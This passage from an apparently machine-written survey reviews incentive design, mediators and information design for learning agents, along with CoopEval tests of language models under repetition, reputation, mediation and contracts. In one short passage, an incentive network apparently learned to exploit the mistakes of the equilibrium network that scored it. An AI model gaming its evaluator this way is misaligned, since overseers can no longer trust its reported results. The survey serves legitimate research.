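The mediators differ more in what they have to know. Zhang and colleagues' mediator needs to know the game and a bound on regret. Its guarantee then covers every learner within that bound, including those that use their regret to take its money, but the mediator must wait a very long time. Huang and colleagues' mediator can finish in 500 steps, but only if its list contains the true learning rule. In the test above, assuming a learning rate of 1.0 when it was 0.7 cut the success rate to 13%. Their approach is therefore better suited to software agents whose training method the mediator knows than to people.

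The two approaches also differ in what they guarantee about the end state. Zhang and colleagues require the target to be an equilibrium, so the payments can fade away while the behaviour stays. Huang and colleagues allow any target but score only the final policies. Their mediator could get both fishing crews to show restraint by the last step, even with the original one-period closure. But the payments would then stop, each crew would again gain 1.2 by grabbing, and crews that kept learning would drift back to it.

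Neither approach covers players who make deals with each other. Monderer and Tennenholtz's two agents, for example, could both choose the fast provider in every round and share the promised payment. The no-regret assumption rules this deal out, because the second agent would get 3 per round when it could have had 4, and its regret would grow without limit. But self-interested agents who can share the payment have no reason to care about that regret, and the mediator would keep paying the first agent 10 per round for as long as the deal lasted.

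## Finding incentives by simulation and optimisation

The fishery is small enough that its designer can work out by hand that a fine of 1.2 makes restraint an equilibrium. A road authority can't do this for thousands of drivers. It wants less congestion but may not know which pattern of driving would achieve that, so it doesn't have the target that steering methods start from. It can instead try different tolls in a simulation and keep the ones that reduce congestion most.

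This is a problem with two levels. At the outer level, the designer chooses incentives $w$. At the inner level, the players respond to the changed game $G(w)$, either by playing an equilibrium or by learning for a while. The designer looks for

$$\max_{w}\ J(w,\pi)\quad\text{such that }\pi\text{ is an equilibrium of }G(w),$$

where $J$ is the designer's objective, including the cost of the incentives. Problems of this form are called bilevel problems, and Ivanov and colleagues' principal, which alternates between the agent's replies and its own contracts, solves one.

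The fishery shows why they are hard. Suppose the designer gradually raises the fine from zero, and the crews respond only to the current state. Below 1.2, mutual grabbing is the only equilibrium, and the catch is worth about 21 in total. Raising the fine slightly in this range changes nothing, so the slope of the objective is zero and a search that follows it can't make progress. The total reaches 40 at a fine of 1.2 if the crews always settle on the best equilibrium, but only at about 2.2 if they settle on the worst. The designer also has to solve or simulate the whole game again for every fine it tries.

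### A planner that anticipates learning

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), a planner adjusts rewards and punishments while the players are still learning, which avoids solving the inner game.

The players' total reward $V$, which excludes the planner's payments, depends on the players' policies. The payments affect it only by changing what the players learn, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives the planner little guidance. Baumann and colleagues' planner therefore predicts how each player's policy parameters $\theta_i$ will change in the next learning step and maximises

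$$V(\theta_1+\Delta\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N+\Delta\theta_N).$$

The designer changes its payments in the direction that makes the players' next learning steps raise the total payoff most. This requires knowing the players' policies and how they learn, or estimating the policies from their actions.

The main tests used three one-shot games with two learners. In each game, mutual cooperation gives both players 3 and mutual defection gives both 1. When only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in Chicken, and 2 and 0 in the Stag Hunt. Each learner initially cooperated 25% of the time. The planner was active for the first 4,000 rounds and off for the next 4,000. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

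| | No planner | With planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| **Chicken** | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

After the planner was removed, cooperation continued in full only in the Stag Hunt, the one game where it is an equilibrium without payments. The return to defection in Chicken lowered the total payoff only slightly, because a defector and a cooperator together still get 5.5, compared with 6 for two cooperators.

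In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation. Once players mostly cooperated, punishing the few defections took smaller payments than rewarding cooperation, so the planner switched to punishment. Nobody had programmed this switch from on-path to off-path payments, and the planner's total payments per round fell towards zero.

The planner did worse when it could only move money between the players. Mutual cooperation fell to 91% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69% in the Stag Hunt, where the spread between runs fits seven successes and three complete failures. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution suits the Stag Hunt badly because it can't make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less so. However, the planner's search also failed to reliably find a rule that works: if a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 1.5, cooperating is dominant in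 all three games.

It also did worse when it had to estimate values from play instead of calculating them exactly. Mutual cooperation was then only 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken, and the planner paid out four to eleven times as much per round across the three games.

### Searching over simulated Markov games

In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) let simulated players learn until their behaviour settles before changing the incentives. If both changed at once, the players and the designer would each be adapting to something that was still changing. Waiting makes each trial slow, so the designer uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which incentives to try. Molina Concha and colleagues use the same method to search for contracts.

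The method applies to Markov potential games. These games have a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes its policy. So players who each try to improve their own value are in effect all trying to increase the potential, and any policies that maximise it form a Nash equilibrium. Many congestion games have this property, which makes the inner problem much easier because the learners' improvements can't cycle.

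Two of the supporting results need qualification. Mguni and colleagues state that the game remains a potential game after the designer changes the rewards. This holds if every player receives the same addition, but can fail if payments differ between players. They also state that the equilibria change continuously with the incentives. Their proof shows that the players' values change continuously, but behaviour can still jump. For example, a driver whose usual road saves her time worth 1 compared with the alternative will stay on it at a toll of 0.99 and leave at 1.01. The traffic on the road then changes even though her payoff is almost the same.

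In the main test, simulated traffic crossed a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads based on part of London. The goal was to even out the flow over certain roads. After 150 trials, the search had found three roads to toll, and the drivers' total welfare was clearly higher than without tolls. If every trial ran for the 6,000 learning steps shown in the results, the search took 900,000 steps.

Another test had 2,000 agents choosing where to locate, as freelance taxi drivers do. Left alone, they clustered in the most attractive places. With the learned rewards, their distribution closely matched the designer's target, and in a second version they also followed a target that moved over three periods. These tests show that the search can handle large simulated populations. They don't establish how real drivers would respond, because the method relies on the simulation describing them accurately.

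### One network for many games

A search like this has to start again for every new game. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) instead trains a neural network that takes a description of a one-shot game and immediately outputs incentives for it.

Training the network requires knowing how a small change in the payoffs changes the equilibrium. Nash equilibria suit this poorly because a game can have several separate ones, and some appear or vanish as the payoffs change. Thoma and colleagues instead use correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by disobeying a mediator's private recommendation, and coarse correlated equilibria, in which players decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation.

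Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another correlated equilibrium, so the set has no gaps. Thoma and colleagues pick the member of the set that spreads probability most evenly, allowing players to lose up to 0.01 by obeying. There is exactly one such equilibrium $\sigma$, and it moves smoothly with the payoffs almost everywhere. If $L$ is the designer's loss and $\theta$ now stands for the network's weights, the chain rule gives

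$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma}\,\frac{d\sigma}{dG}\,\frac{dG}{d\theta}.$$

Computing $d\sigma/dG$ exactly would be too slow, so a second network, already trained to predict equilibria, approximates it. Its weights stay fixed while the first network learns.

The researchers trained a separate incentive network for each of three tasks. One task was writing contracts for two agents whose actions the principal can't see, and another was setting taxes so that two players choosing machines for their jobs don't overload one of them. The contract network handled games from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 actions, and the tax network went up to 12 by 12. Both networks' proposals looked much better when evaluated with the equilibrium network than with an exact solver. The percentages in the table show how often an intervention did no harm.

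| | Judged by the network | Judged by the exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| **Contracts, correlated: principal's gain** | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) |
| **Contracts, coarse: principal's gain** | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) |
| **Taxes, correlated: time saved** | 0.339 (88%) | 0.096 (57%) |
| **Taxes, coarse: time saved** | 0.211 (99%) | 0.050 (84%) |

With correlated equilibria, nearly half the contracts left the principal worse off than offering nothing. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the incentive network learned to exploit the equilibrium network's mistakes, and they suggest continuing to train the equilibrium network on the games that the incentive network produces. As a simple safeguard, the designer can also solve the proposed game exactly before announcing anything, and offer nothing if the result is bad.

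The proposed contracts were still useful as starting points. When an ordinary local search started from them and used the exact solver, the average gain under correlated equilibria rose from 0.05 to 0.29, and 93% of the contracts did no harm.

In the third task, the network had to produce a game whose equilibrium matched a given pattern of play. Measured with the exact solver, the average distance between the equilibrium and the target was 0.175 for correlated equilibria and 0.071 for coarse correlated equilibria, compared with 0.4 for a game in which all outcomes are equally likely.

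### The starting point can decide the result

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a principal that pays several agents, each facing its own Markov decision process. One agent's actions don't affect another's states or rewards, so there is no game among the agents, but the principal's reward depends on their joint behaviour.

Wei and colleagues turn the inner problem into a constraint. The principal chooses payments and the agents' policies together, but each agent must do as well as it could with its best policy under those payments:

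$$\sum_i V_i(\pi_i;x_i)-\sum_i V_i^*(x_i)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $x_i$ are the payments to agent $i$ and $V_i^*$ is the highest value the agent can get. No agent can exceed its own maximum, so the constraint holds only if all of them are behaving optimally. If an agent has several best policies, the principal gets to pick among them. This is optimistic, since the cheapest payment often leaves an agent exactly indifferent.

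The algorithm follows gradients towards a stationary point, where no small change looks better. After $K$ steps of size $\xi$, the best point so far is within order $\sqrt\xi+1/\sqrt{\xi K}$ of being stationary. Taking more steps doesn't shrink the first term, so a more accurate answer needs smaller steps as well as more of them.

The search can stop at a bad stationary point. In an example from the paper, two agents each have a goal, and the principal wants each to go to the other's. The principal gains 5 if one agent switches and 6 if both do. One agent will switch for a payment of 1 and the other for 2. Paying only the first agent leaves the principal with 4, the most it can get, while paying only the second or paying both leaves it with 3. But if the principal starts by paying nothing, a small payment costs money and changes no one's behaviour, so zero is a stationary point and the search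 stays there.

The same thing happened in a test with two robots on a 6 by 6 grid. The principal wanted both robots to finish at places they liked less than their favourite goal. All runs began with payments of 2 to each robot, but with different guesses about the robots' policies. The principal ended up with 0.07 when the guesses were the robots' own best policies, 8.94 when they were the policies the principal liked best, and 1.75 from a third starting point. The robots' final policies were always almost exactly optimal for them, so the constraint was working. The starting policies exist only in the principal's computer, so the principal can try many of them and keep the best result.

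### Learning what the players want

Simulating players requires knowing what they want. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a planner that knows which actions it wants the players to take but has to learn their costs from how they respond.

Each player chooses a number, such as how much electricity to use. The costs must satisfy a convexity condition that guarantees exactly one Nash equilibrium. A payment proportional to each player's action is then enough to make the planner's chosen outcome the equilibrium. Suppose a player's effort $x$ costs it $x^2$ and the planner wants an effort of 0.5. The marginal cost there is 1, so the planner pays 1 per unit of effort, and the player minimises $x^2-x$ by choosing 0.5. If the planner doesn't want to spend anything, it can recover the payment with a fixed charge of 0.5, which the model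 doesn't let the player refuse.

A planner that doesn't know the players' costs can offer different rates of pay and observe how they respond. Whenever a player chooses an action strictly inside its permitted range, its marginal cost must equal the rate of pay. Each such response therefore gives an equation for the unknown cost, which the planner estimates by least squares. The planner has to keep varying the rate to learn, but a random rate produces the wrong behaviour. Vasileiou and colleagues' planner therefore offers random rates only when its accumulated information falls below a slowly rising threshold. Otherwise it uses the rate that its current estimates recommend.

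Regret here measures how far the planner's results fall short of those of a planner that knows the costs. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the sum of the squared shortfalls over $t$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt t\log t$. Because squaring shrinks small shortfalls, the unsquared shortfalls could add up to roughly $t^{3/4}$, but their average still goes to zero. The same bounds hold when random disturbances affect the players' responses, provided the planner repeats each test rate three times to separate the disturbance from the cost.

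In simulations with three players, the errors shrank at about the predicted rates. In another simulation, the planner assumed polynomial costs when the true costs were trigonometric, and its error levelled off above zero because more data can't fix a model of the wrong form.

The proofs also assume that players respond to each offer as if there were no later ones. A player who looks ahead can gain by misrepresenting its cost. In the example above, suppose the player acts during the test rounds as if its cost were $2x^2$. The planner then pays 2 per unit and charges 1. The player chooses an effort of 1, and its net cost is $1-2+1=0$, instead of the 0.25 it would have after honest responses. The planner updates its estimates only in test rounds, which become rarer, so the player seldom has to act this way. Unlike the dynamic pivot mechanism, this scheme doesn't set its payments to remove such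 incentives.

### The same problem with states

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to games with states. (This is not the team that steered no-regret learners.) The next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and costs are quadratic. The planner knows how the state evolves but not the players' preferences.

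The players interact over many seasons, each with a fixed number of periods. At the start of a season, the planner announces payments that depend on the state and on each player's action. The players then play an open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each player commits to a plan for the whole season and doesn't revise it if another player departs from theirs. Zhang and colleagues assume this equilibrium is unique. If the planner knew the players' preferences, it could use the paper's formula to set payments that make the social optimum the equilibrium and add up to zero over the season.

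A planner that must learn uses the formula with its current estimates and adds small random changes, which shrink over time. Its average shortfall and average net payment both go to zero, but the bounds on them fall slowly when the state has many components. If there are $n$ components and the random changes shrink at the best rate, the bound on the shortfall falls roughly as $H^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over $H$ seasons. Halving it takes 32 times as many seasons with two components and about two million times as many with ten.

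The test simulated three countries polluting two bodies of water over seasons of 15 periods each. The planner's estimates steadily improved. A planner that used its best estimate every season, without the random changes, soon stopped learning because its payments no longer varied enough to reveal anything new.

Open-loop play is a strong restriction for a Markov game because players can't react to the state. A fishing crew, for example, watches the stocks and can change its plan halfway through the season. Zhang and colleagues leave equilibria with state-dependent strategies for future work.

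### Checking an incentive after the search

When a search stops, the designer has an incentive and a set of simulated policies, but still has to check whether those policies are an equilibrium. Learners may stop changing their policies because they have nothing to gain or because they explore too little. In a small game, the one-step deviation test shows whether the policies are an equilibrium. In a large one, the designer can freeze all the policies but one, train a new player against them, and see whether it earns more than the player it replaced. Like Ivanov and colleagues' tests, this can't prove that no profitable deviation exists.

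Real players may also reach a different equilibrium from the one the simulated players reach. If the simulated crews in the fishery start out restraining themselves, the search will return a fine of 1.2, which is too small for crews that start out suspicious. A designer can guard against this by running the inner simulation from several starting points and judging each incentive by its worst result. If one of those starting points is mutual grabbing, the search will return a fine above 2.

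### Trying learned rules on people

Real people may not play an equilibrium. In public goods experiments, for example, they usually contribute more than purely selfish players would. Researchers at DeepMind therefore built their simulated players from records of human behaviour.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues gave groups of four people unequal amounts of money. The players decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then divided among them by a rule. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, and used reinforcement learning to find a rule that these simulated players would vote for. New participants then tried both the learned rule and one designed by people, and a majority voted for the learned rule. It partly made up for the unequal starting amounts and gave little to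 players who had contributed only a small share of their money.

Koster and colleagues later used the same approach for a common-pool resource. A planner handed out resources from a shared pool, and players could keep them or return some to help the pool grow. With real participants, the learned planner produced a larger and more equally shared surplus than the simpler rules it was compared with. It gave more when the pool was fuller, and temporarily gave less to people who had returned little. The researchers then wrote a similar rule that they could explain to the players, who preferred it.

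These experiments are the best evidence that a designer can use simulated players in place of people when looking for a rule. But the simulated players had learned from people playing the same kind of game, and the researchers then checked the rules on new participants. A road authority that simulates perfectly selfish drivers has neither based its simulation on how people actually drive nor tested the resulting rule on them.

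## Mediators, and how language models use the mechanisms they are offered

Most of the designers discussed so far change the players' payoffs. A designer who cannot pay or fine the players can still offer to act for them, or choose what they know when they act. Neither method changes the rewards or transitions.

### A mediator that acts for those who delegate

In this section, a mediator is a trusted third party that chooses actions for any player who delegates to it. Delegation is voluntary, and the mediator's plan says what it will do for each possible group of delegators. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied such mediators in one-shot games. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended them to Markov games and trained the mediator by reinforcement learning. (This is an earlier work than the principal-agent study, with different co-authors.)

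In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone:

| | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Cooperate** | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| **Delegate** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 0, because the mediator defects against a defector. In the other two columns, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 0 by either defecting or delegating. But any chance that the other player will delegate makes delegating strictly better.

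The same plan works in the fishery. The mediator restrains for both crews if both delegate and grabs for a crew that delegates alone. With the original one-period closure and no fine, two crews that always delegate get 20 each. If a crew stays out for one opening, the mediator grabs for its neighbour, and the crew that stayed out gets at most $2+0.9\times18=18.2$. No fine is needed because a crew can no longer grab while its neighbour restrains.

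The crews pay nothing, but they must give up control of their boats. If a crew could delegate and then grab in secret, it would be tempted to do so, as before. Ivanov and colleagues assume this cannot happen, and suggest that cryptography might one day replace the trusted third party.

### Keeping a third player from free-riding

With more than two players, a player who does not delegate to the mediator can benefit from the cooperation of those who do. In a public goods game from the same paper, each of three players can contribute one unit. The total is doubled and shared equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two do, each of them gains 1/3 and the third gains 4/3.

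A mediator that maximises the total reward of the players who delegate, which Ivanov and colleagues call naive, will contribute for any two players. The third then prefers to stay out, because it gains 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining. A better mediator contributes only 75% of the time when two players delegate, which lowers the third player's expected gain from staying out to $0.75\times4/3=1$, the same as from joining. Contributing less often would give the third player a stronger reason to join, but it would also reduce the two delegators' reward if the third player never joins.

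In general, delegating must be worth at least as much to each player as staying out. If $C$ is the set of players who delegate and $V_i$ is player $i$'s long-run value, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(C\cup\{i\})\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(C\setminus\{i\})\big].$$

The average is over the other players' possible decisions, because nobody knows who else will delegate. The paper states this as two constraints, one for players inside the group and one for those outside. Since players decide separately, both constraints reduce to the same inequality, but they give the mediator two ways to satisfy it: treating player $i$ better when $i$ joins, or cooperating less when $i$ stays out.

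The mediator learns to do both through its training reward. When it acts for player $i$, this reward is

$$\sum_{j\in C}r_j+\lambda_i r_i-\sum_{j\notin C}\mu_j r_j.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are never negative. They rise while players would do better outside the group and fall while they would do better inside. To compare the two cases, the mediator trains a network that estimates what each player would have earned by making the opposite choice. The players have their own networks and learn only from their own rewards. A solution always exists, because the mediator can copy what the players would have done on their own.

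### What the trained mediators achieved

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players cooperated less than 1% of the time without a mediator. With the naive mediator, each player delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate only if both delegated. The table shows results for the public goods games, where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody does.

| | No mediator | Naive | Constrained |
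|---|---|---|---|
| **One round, 3 players** | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| **One round, 10 players** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| **One round, 25 players** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| **Ten turns, 3 players, choice every turn** | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| **Ten turns, 3 players, one choice for the whole game** | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| **Ten turns, 10 players, choice every turn** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| **Ten turns, 10 players, one choice for the whole game** | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

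In the one-round game with three players, the constrained mediator contributed for two delegators 77% of the time, close to the theoretical 75%.

In the ten-turn version, players can contribute half of what they hold each turn, so early contributions compound. The outcome then depends heavily on how long a player must delegate for. If all three players always contribute, each holding grows by half every turn, from 1 to about 57.7. A player who stays out for all ten turns while the other two contribute ends with about 15.7. Few would choose that, so even the naive mediator succeeds when players decide once, for the whole game, whether to delegate. When they decide every turn, a player gains by staying out of the last one, which multiplies their holding by 1.67 instead of 1.5.

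The behaviour that emerges from learning is an equilibrium only if the players find the profitable deviations. Ivanov and colleagues say that it is always an equilibrium, since players are free to deviate, but the three-player game with a choice every turn is a counterexample. There, the naive mediator ended up with two delegators and one free-rider. This was not an equilibrium because, ignoring discounting, a player who always stayed out could have finished with about 19.5 instead of 15.7 by delegating only in the first turn.

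In an asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first player 5 and itself nothing. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. The naive mediator chose the sacrifice because 5 is the highest total, so the second player refused to delegate. The best plan that both players will accept picks cooperation or sacrifice at random with equal probability, for an average total of 4.5. The trained mediator reached 4.35. Under the best plan, the first player gets 3.5 on average and the second gets 1, the same as it would get without a mediator. The constraint protects players from losing by delegating, but it doesn't guarantee each of them a share of the gains.

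### Choosing what the players know

A designer who can't act for anybody may still know something that the players don't. Information design is the study of what such a designer should reveal. It usually assumes that the designer commits in advance to a rule for sending signals, and that the players know the rule. The designer can then simply recommend actions, provided that the players want to follow the recommendations. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this obedience condition as

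$$\sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(a\mid s)\,\big[w(s,a)-w(s,a')\big]\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all }a,a'.$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, $\varphi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the designer recommends $a$ in that state, and $w$ is the player's payoff. A player who is told to play $a$ must do at least as well with $a$ as with any alternative $a'$, on average over the states in which it might have received that recommendation.

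Suppose the fishery's stock is sometimes fragile, and when it is, a grab closes the fishery for three periods instead of one. Only an agency knows whether the stock is fragile. A fine will keep the crews restrained from the next opening on, but it isn't in force today. A crew that grabs today while the other restrains gains 1.2 if the stock is robust and loses about 1.88 if it is fragile.

If the chance of a fragile stock is 30%, grabbing gains about 0.28 on average, so crews that know nothing else will grab. If the agency always tells the truth, the crews hold back only when the stock is fragile. The agency can do better by issuing a warning whenever the stock is fragile and also two thirds of the time when it is robust. A crew that hears the warning and grabs anyway risks $0.3\times1.88\approx0.563$ for a gain of $0.7\times\tfrac23\times1.2=0.56$, so it is just willing to hold back. The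 crews then hold back 77% of the time. The agency has to stick to its rule, though, because if it issued the warning every time, the warning would carry no information and the crews would ignore it.

In a Markov game, the probability $P(s)$ becomes the frequency with which state $s$ comes up in play, and the payoff $w$ becomes a long-run value. Both depend on the signals, because signals change what players do, which affects the states that follow. An accurate signal can therefore leave players worse off. Suppose there is no fine, and the stock is equally likely to be fragile or robust at every opening. If the agency publishes nothing, grabbing loses about 0.34 on average, so restraint is an equilibrium and the open fishery is worth 20 to each crew. If the agency publishes its survey, restraint can't last at openings where the stock is robust. Even if the crews still show restraint whenever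 the stock is fragile, the fishery is worth only about 13.8 to each crew.

Withholding the survey doesn't work if the crews can get it elsewhere. *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021) studies a designer who controls one of several sources of signals. Each player picks one signal per period and then acts. Obedience here means that players prefer the designer's signal to the others. Zhang and Zhu prove that the designer needs to consider only obedient signals, because any equilibrium policy it can bring about by other means can also be brought about when every player picks the designer's signal. A crew with access to an honest survey would use it to time its grabs, so the agency's vague warning would not satisfy obedience. Zhang and Zhu's *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2021) gives conditions that a goal must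 meet to be achievable this way, and points out that the designer could also be an adversary spreading disinformation.

Learning adds another difficulty because an untrained sender's signals are almost random. A learning receiver soon ignores them, and the sender then gets no useful feedback. Lin and colleagues argue that recommending exact actions makes this worse, because the receiver can only obey or ignore them, and a few bad recommendations are enough to make it stop following them. Their method allows a larger set of signals and trains the sender to account for how the receiver's actions respond to them. They report that it works in a hiring game and a navigation game.

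No signal can help if one action is best under every belief. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a player does better by defecting whatever it learns. Signals also cannot help crews that respond only to the current state and know that a closure always lasts one period.

### Language models with four mechanisms

Theory can show that a mechanism has a good equilibrium, but players still have to find it. *CoopEval* tested how well six language models released in 2024 and 2025 do so: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

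The models played four one-shot social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 1. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each gets that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Undercutting leads both down to 2.
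- **Public goods.** Three players each keep one unit or contribute it, and contributions grow by half before everyone shares them equally.
- **Trust.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives both 10. Neither gives both 4.

The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own total points. The prompts used neutral labels for the actions (A0, A1 and so on) and didn't name the game. Each model gave a probability for each action, and a program used those probabilities to draw one. The researchers ran almost every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in all.

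Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 80% after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. One version showed what a partner had done recently, and the other also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a design, and the players voted on which one to use. Players could then delegate to the winning mediator. A winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

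The study proves that, under each mechanism, any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game can be achieved in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mechanisms that depend on repetition need enough rounds for this to hold, and for reputation the proof covers the version with the longer records. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't determine which mechanism should do best. The table rescales the average scores so that 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates.

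| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation, longer records** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
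| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts have the highest average, but their lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation 0.77.

It is also easiest to design a bad mediator for the public goods game. If the mediator contributes whenever at least two players delegate, the third gets 2 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. The naive mediator had this flaw. The models' proposals made delegation a Nash equilibrium 80 to 89% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, but about 22 percentage points less often in the other two games.

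Payoffs can be unequal even when their average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than a player gets from full cooperation, because other players were paying it. GPT-4o scored 0.45.

The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, the average fell to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with mediation or contracts. These results are encouraging because the models that cooperated with one another also did best under these mechanisms. But only the original six models could spread, so the simulation doesn't show how well the mechanisms would work against a model trained to exploit them.

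### Why some mechanisms were easier to use

Tewolde, one of the study's lead authors, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (written for the Cooperative AI Foundation) that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility". A contract states how the payoffs change, and a mediator reduces the final decision to whether to delegate. Reputation requires a model to read a history, make a prediction from it and decide how to respond.

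Some evidence supports this. Models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Scores were also lower with longer records (0.23, compared with 0.32), although the difference is within the study's margins of error. But reputation worked better when another round was less likely, which legibility doesn't explain and which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

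Another explanation that fits at least as well is that the ranking depends on whether a model has to predict what its partner will do. A good contract makes cooperation dominant, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma a good mediator makes delegation weakly dominant, so the model doesn't need to make this prediction. Repetition and reputation give it a reason to cooperate only if it expects others to respond in the right way.

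The study's baseline game, a Stag Hunt, helps separate the two explanations, because players there mainly need a reason to expect each other to cooperate. The mechanisms ranked in the reverse order in this game. The models averaged 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5 with the two kinds of reputation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediation and 4.33 with contracts, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism. If contracts were simply the easiest mechanism to read, they shouldn't have come last. Records of past play may have been enough to reassure the models, while contracts added complications that the weaker models handled badly.

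The procedures also differed. Mediation and contracts included a round of proposals and voting, so one good design could help everybody. With the reputation systems, the models had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour. Tewolde acknowledges both points and says the results concern these particular implementations. A direct test of legibility would change only how the prompt presents a mechanism, for example by replacing a partner's history with a one-line summary.

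A signal can also mislead models even when it is easy to read. Tewolde reports follow-up experiments in which models saw a score for how similar their partner was to them. The models generally cooperated more when the score was higher, and it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or a random control.

### From one-off games to longer ones

In these tests, players may have a history of earlier rounds, but their actions don't change the payoffs in later ones, so a model can write a good contract from the payoff table alone. Relying only on immediate payoffs would make the penalty larger than necessary in the fishery, and too small in a game where grabbing made later grabbing easier.

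The badly written contracts in Huang and colleagues' fishing simulation suggest that a model that can write a good contract for a single round may still write a poor one when fish stocks carry over between rounds. *CoopEval* leaves sequential dilemmas to future work. Its results show which mechanisms these models could use when the right answer was simple. That ability is probably necessary but not sufficient for success in a longer game.

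Because these models were instructed to maximise their own points, the tests measure how well a model pursues its own interest under each mechanism, not how it would behave by default. When Huang and colleagues gave their models no goal, the models usually kept to agreements that nobody enforced.

### Choosing which agent to send

People who use AI agents first choose which agent to use, and the best choice may depend on which agents other people choose. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that designers should intervene in this game of choosing agents as well as in the game the agents then play.

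In one example, two parties send agents to negotiate a contract. Each chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool improves efficiency but also shifts bargaining power towards the second party. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models and the second uses the tool, for a payoff of 3.90 each. If both used expensive models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, both parties still use cheap models, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The first party's payoff rises to 4.62, while the second's falls slightly to 3.85.

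A platform can also coordinate agents' choices with a signal. Suppose the agents can negotiate in ordinary language, which gives the parties 5 and 3, or in a structured format, which gives them 3 and 5. If they choose different formats, each loses 2. Agreeing on either format is an equilibrium, but each format favours one side. The platform can toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Each party then averages 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, since it would lose 2 if the formats differed.

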